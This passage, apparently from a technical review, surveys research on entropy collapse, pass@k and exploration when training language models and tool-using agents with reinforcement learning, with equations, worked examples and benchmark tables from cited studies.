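averaged over the positions in the text. If the model hesitates equally between two tokens, the entropy at that position is 0.69. It is 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.06 for 99–1. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a substantial fall during training that ends at a markedly low level. In its experiments, models with a more severe collapse also had confidence levels that matched their accuracy less well.

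*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the collapse as a feedback loop. Training makes successful tokens more likely, which lowers entropy. The model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training in all runs without a countermeasure, and that performance then levelled off. An equation with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between performance R and entropy H:

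R = −a eᴴ + b.

On this account, a model improves by losing entropy, so its performance can rise no further than b − a, reached when entropy is zero. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a model with an entropy of 1 scores 0.33, one with an entropy of 0.1 scores 0.49, and the ceiling is 0.50.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to tokens that are both likely and successful. Reinforcing a rare successful token raises entropy, while reinforcing a common one lowers it, and common ones dominate in practice. Two of their remedies restrict only the tokens that contribute most to the fall. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes in their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists settings for KL-Cov that apply the penalty to one token in 5,000. An earlier remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper clipping limit. With a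 limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 is no longer reinforced once its probability passes 0.012, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the instructions for running these methods in the training library verl, gives the results below. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks, and AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems. The models, Qwen2.5, have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

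| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

Preserving entropy therefore helped, and it helped the larger model more. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, also found that test scores improved with an ordinary entropy bonus, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports weak gains or none from such bonuses. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy also fell when the rewards were random, and that performance can improve while entropy rises. A model can thus lose entropy without learning anything, and Cui and colleagues' equation describes a common course of training but does not have to hold for every method.

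### Pass@k and the dispute over it

A high average score cannot show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or only solves familiar kinds more reliably. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256. To reduce noise, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

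pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before reinforcement learning, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

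Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after RLVR, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts per problem.

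The table gives one 7-billion-parameter model's scores during a separate training run on 2,000 mathematics problems. The scores are for 821 test problems of the same kind and for MATH500, a different benchmark.

| GRPO training steps | Same kind, pass@1 | Same kind, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
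| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% corresponds to about 43 problems. Most of it came after step 150, when the average score was barely rising. The narrowing did not occur with every algorithm. In a comparison of six, three matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 on the first test, and all six did so on MATH500. Differences of half a point mean little, because a problem that the model solves on average once in 256 attempts has only a 63% chance of counting as solved.

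To check whether the original models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original model had also solved.

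Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When the researchers increased the trained model's randomness until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 also raised pass@k, but not to the original's level. However, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its pass@k above the original's at every k, showing that it could learn from outside examples what it had not learned from its own attempts.

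Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would have this effect. In their run, pass@256 fell as training continued, so any benefit of longer training must depend on how long it runs or how researchers set it up.

The variety of solutions a model learns from before reinforcement learning also matters. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that first trained on solutions they had written using several different strategies. After reinforcement learning, their average pass@64 was 48.1% with 16 strategies and 47.6% with 64, compared with 44.2% for models that skipped this stage. The researchers suspect that 16 worked best because GRPO sampled 16 answers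 at a time, so one group could include nearly every strategy.

### When a gain on some problems costs others

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation for the narrowing. In this model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, which it uses for all questions. If strategy j has a probability of w₀ⱼ before training and an average success rate of fⱼ, then after a training time τ its probability is proportional to

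w₀ⱼ exp(τfⱼ).

Suppose strategy A always solves 60% of the questions, strategy B always solves a different 10%, and neither solves anything else. The model initially uses each strategy half of the time. With τ = 10, it uses B 0.7% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 35% to 60%, but the chance of solving a question that B solves within eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 5.2%. Overall, pass@8 falls from 70% to 61%.

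Liu proves that if each strategy solves some questions that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one question. For the original model to have a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k, the success rate must also fall on the hardest questions. If one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every question, the model can switch to it without any loss. If each question had its own policy, ideal training would not lower any success rate. The loss arises because questions share strategies, much as the T-maze agents lost a correct response because different situations shared weights.

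The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so it describes how training redistributes the abilities a language model already has. It does not settle the dispute, because it cannot show whether training could also create a new strategy, for example by combining old ones.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that uses tools receives new information after each action, such as an error message or a search result. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning expanded the range of tasks such agents could solve. The trained agent's lead over the original grew as the number of attempts increased. When they trained the agent to imitate recorded solutions to the same tasks, it solved fewer of them when allowed many attempts. They attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration.

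Zhu, Jin and colleagues confirmed the wider range in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), but found that it depended on how many turns the agent had. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents built on Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts. BudgetMix is a version of GRPO that varies the number of turns during training.

| Task | Turns allowed | Original model | GRPO | BudgetMix |
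|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming with feedback | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Calling software tools | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Querying databases | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary training gave no advantage when agents had only a quarter of the usual turns. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues gave both agents the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agent had mainly learned to recover from errors, which requires extra turns.

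The trained agent's individual actions were also fairly likely under the original model, but whole sequences of them were not. Small changes in the probability of each action compound over a long task, as in the combination lock. Raising the probability of each correct move from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance of 20 in a row from about one in a million to one in 87. An original model may therefore be able to do every step and still never complete the task in any practical number of attempts, so the dispute over pass@k is partly about how large a k to consider.

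An agent that always trained with a generous limit on turns has no experience with a tight one. BudgetMix helps by varying the training environments to include tight limits, so its success isn't evidence that more exploration within the old environments would have worked as well.

### Wider exploration and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these results concern problems similar to those in training. A more direct test appeared in August 2026, when Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *STATE2STATE*, turned exploration itself into training tasks. They used two text-based simulators. In ALFWorld an agent does household chores, such as cooling an object and putting it away, and in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments. Their method works as follows:

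1. A program takes random valid actions for hundreds of steps per episode and records what it observes.
2. The researchers remove error messages and other uninformative observations, then repeat each remaining route three times to check that it reliably leads to the same observation.
3. The language model gets an observation as its goal and earns a reward of 1 if it produces exactly that observation.
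4. After 80 training steps on such goals, it trains on ordinary tasks.

The next table gives success rates in ScienceWorld for Qwen3-4B. The second set of tests comes from a different distribution than the training tasks.

| Training before ordinary tasks | Familiar distribution | Different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.00 | 48.25 |
| Goals found by a language model | 54.75 | 50.50 |
| Goals found by random exploration | 59.75 | 51.25 |

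Random exploration supplied better goals than Qwen-Plus, a much stronger language model. Lei and colleagues suggest that Qwen-Plus visited a narrower set of states because it tended to explore as if it had a human task to complete. But the advantage of random exploration was almost entirely on familiar kinds of task. On unfamiliar kinds it was 0.75 points, or three tasks out of 400, which is far too small to show a difference. Random exploration was also easier here than it would be in free text, because the simulator supplied a list of valid actions and the researchers steered the exploration towards movement first and manipulation later.

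The method as a whole gave stronger evidence of generalization when the model had first learned from expert demonstrations. Training on the exploration goals after the demonstrations and before the ordinary tasks raised success from 65.0% to 70.75% on the familiar distribution and from 51.75% to 61.0% on the different one. These models also trained for longer than the others, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from exploration.

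A transfer experiment compared two ways of preparing a model to learn ALFWorld's tasks. One model first trained on exploration goals in ScienceWorld, and another trained for the same number of steps on ScienceWorld's ordinary tasks. Both then trained in ALFWorld, as did a third model without preparation. On 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the model prepared with exploration goals solved 90.3%, the model prepared with ordinary tasks solved 87.3%, and the unprepared model solved 85.8%. Exploration goals transferred better, but the lead over ordinary preparation was only four tasks. Because all three models trained in ALFWorld, the experiment did not measure how an agent copes with a wholly new environment.

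*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains agents in one environment and tests them in others. Most agents improved in the other environments too, but they did much worse there than in the one they had trained in, and some did worse than before training.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration more directly in *Look Before You Leap*. They listed places, objects and possible actions in each environment and let agents look around for up to 100 steps without a task. Training with ordinary GRPO reduced the average share of these that Qwen3-4B discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, discovered 89.5%, so not all language models explore as poorly as these small ones.

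Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary training with training that rewarded the share discovered, at a ratio of five to one. On ordinary tasks, this raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 73.9% to 77.2%. When the agent could also explore before receiving its task, success rose to 79.5%. Exploring first did not improve the success of the ordinarily trained agent.

The difference was clearest when agents failed. In those cases, the ordinarily trained agent repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the agent also trained to explore repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered in 20.1% of cases. The repetition looks like that of the DQN that kept guessing the same wrong label, though Ye and colleagues did not test whether it had the same cause.

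A further test changed ALFWorld by moving objects, altering what certain actions required and adding distracting items. The ordinarily trained agent's performance dropped substantially, while the performance of the agent that trained to explore and then explored before acting fell the least. This supports the idea that exploration helps in unfamiliar conditions. However, much of the benefit may come from exploring the changed home before acting, rather than from having seen more states in training.

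### Agents that see only part of a website or screen

An agent on a shopping website sees one page at a time and may have to open several before it knows which product fits a request. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B to use early attempts at a task to gather information for later ones. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent three attempts. After a failure, the agent writes a comment on what went wrong and keeps it for the next attempt. An action in the first attempt earns credit for later rewards too:

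return = reward in attempt 1 + 0.6 × reward in attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward in attempt 3.

If a first attempt reveals information that raises the second attempt's chance of success from 20% to 80%, that information is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the agent. In ordinary training it would be worth nothing, because each attempt counts separately.

The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The researchers gave both methods the same number of attempts per update. WebShop simulates a shopping website, Minesweeper hides the contents of its cells, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, shows the whole board.

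| Environment | Ordinary, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |

In the two environments with hidden information, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better by the third. It gave up some immediate success to learn about the task, which is what an agent should do when it will have another chance, according to the theory of the epistemic POMDP. In Sokoban, where nothing is hidden, LaMer did no worse on the first attempt. A shopping agent that can buy only once would do better with ordinary training.

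LaMer also helped with types of task that were absent from training. The researchers trained agents on four types of household chore in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. On tasks that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. On tasks with two objects to place, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. These are the largest gains on unfamiliar tasks among the language-model agent experiments described here. The agent had learned how to explore, which carried over better than the solutions to particular chores. Part of the lead may come from extra attempts, and the new chores took place in the same kind of simulated home.

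There is less evidence from real software interfaces. Lei and colleagues applied their exploration goals to MAI-UI-8B, a model that operates a phone by looking at its screen. Its success rate on 117 tasks, many of which spanned several apps, rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, a gain of about four tasks. They did not train a second model on ordinary phone tasks for comparison, because suitable tasks were scarce. The result suggests that the method can work on software interfaces, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploration.

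Researchers have continued to adapt older exploration methods to language models. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bonuses for entropy and curiosity, along with methods that reward a set of answers for its variety. The controlled training experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much the largest models would gain. They were also run on benchmarks, so they can't show that poor exploration caused any particular failure of an agent in everyday use.
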